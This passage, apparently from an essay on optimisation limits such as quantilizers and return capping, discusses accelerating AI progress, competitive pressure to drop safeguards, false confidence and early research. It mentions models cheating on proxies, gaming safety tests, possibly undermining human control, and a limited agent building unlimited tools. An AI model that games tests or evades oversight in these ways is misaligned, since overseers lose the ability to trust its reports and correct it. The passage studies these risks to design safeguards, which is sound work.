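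Capability limits of this kind disappear as models improve, and the models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

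Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

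A safety margin that would have lasted twelve months at the earlier pace of progress would last six months at twice that pace, nearly eleven at 1.1 times, and about four at 2.9 times. If progress keeps accelerating, the margin will be shorter still. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so the margin may shrink more slowly for messy real-world work.

A soft limit doesn't expire in quite the same way, because a quantilizer with the same q and base distribution has the same cap even when it runs on faster hardware. But companies replace their models every few months. If each new model becomes the base distribution for the next quantilizer, h can change a great deal while q stays the same, so a value of q that was safe with one model might not be safe with the next.

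A plan to use limits only until systems become too strong depends on people recognising when that happens. Developers may not find out in time, because testing is struggling to keep up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

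### Competition

Companies may drop limits on optimisation before their systems become too strong for the limits to work. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. Limits on optimisation are tempting to remove because doing so improves the product immediately.

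Anthropic has removed from its safety policy a commitment to slow or stop development, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects to the removal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the change was necessary for flexibility and argues that a company can raise industry standards much more effectively if its own models are among the best.

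However, companies do sometimes accept commercial losses or delays for safety. Amodei cites Anthropic's strict safeguards on biology, which he says were commercially costly. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the security incidents of 2026. In both cases the danger was concrete and visible. Caps on optimisation are not linked to any comparable incident, so they are more likely to last if companies give up very little by using them or if they apply only to a few dangerous tasks.

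Regulators could ease the pressure by requiring every company to use a limit. Inspecting q alone would not be enough, because a company could report a reassuring q while starting from a model that often cheats. A useful rule would also have to cover h, which would require agreement on what counts as harm and how to look for it.

### False confidence

A limit that works could still increase total harm if it encourages people to use AI more widely. If it makes each use ten times safer and a company responds by using the system twenty times as much, the expected number of accidents doubles. This may be worthwhile if the accidents are small and the work is valuable, but if the harm is irreversible, the safeguard has made matters worse.

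People may also trust a limit to prevent harms it was never meant to cover. A cap of 128 does not limit a harm that the base model already does in one run out of five, even though it may sound like general protection. Arbital's advice is to make every part of a system as safe as possible, then add fallbacks in case some parts fail anyway, and never to plan on needing the fallbacks. By that standard, a company misuses a quantilizer if it treats having one as a reason to leave a known fault in its proxy.

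The danger of false confidence also applies to monitors, tests and every other partial safeguard. Cotra writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the existing tests. A limit with stated assumptions is at least easier to question, because anyone can ask for the measured h, the number of runs behind it and the date when someone last checked it. The danger of false confidence is a much stronger reason to publish those figures than to have no limit.

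### Developing limits before anyone uses them

No developer is known to use the purpose-built designs, so researchers who work on them now are preparing for demand that may never come. One reason to do it anyway is that the research is slow, and if a serious accident made companies want such limits, they would want them within months. Taylor published the quantilizer in 2015, Carey tested it on three simple games in 2019, and in 2025 Benjamin Kolb was still planning tests on small language models.

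Cheap partial versions could be ready sooner. The first step in Kolb's plan, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, changes one part of an existing learning algorithm. It replaces the agent's total reward r with

log σ(r − β),

where β is a target and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. With β = 10, raising the reward from 5 to 10 improves the agent's score by about 4.3. Raising it from 15 to 100 improves the score by less than 0.01, so the agent has almost no reason to try. Kolb wanted a team of only three or four people for the project.

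Work on finding the right amount of optimisation could be useful even if nobody ever deploys a quantilizer. Goldilocks' Law implies that some small amount of optimisation can help even with a poor proxy, and developers already choose how much to apply whenever they set a KL penalty or a number of samples. Better methods would improve those choices.

According to Kolb, the most obvious downside is that the project would take the participants' time away from other work and, if successful, might draw other researchers away from better ideas. Strong alternatives include repairing faulty tests.

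Fast AI progress makes early work more urgent, but it also means that a design needing another ten years will probably arrive too late. AI may speed up the research itself, at least where success is easy to measure, as it is for return capping. Success is not easy to measure when the problem is finding a trusted base distribution for tasks that take an agent several weeks, and without one even a polished quantilizer would be of little use.

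A little work on the simple versions is therefore easier to justify than a large programme to perfect the full designs. However, researchers can now test whether a limited agent builds an unlimited one, which is a question about the full designs. Arbital predicted that they would have to study this in theory, because the machine learning of the time could hardly exhibit the problem. Agents can now write and train other models, so researchers could give one a modest target, let it write its own tools, and count how often those tools maximise.

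Measuring s and h for real agents would be useful whichever safeguard is adopted. A company needs to know how often its agent does serious harm to decide what to monitor, which actions should require human approval and when to withdraw a model. It could use the same measurements to determine whether a cap could protect anyone.
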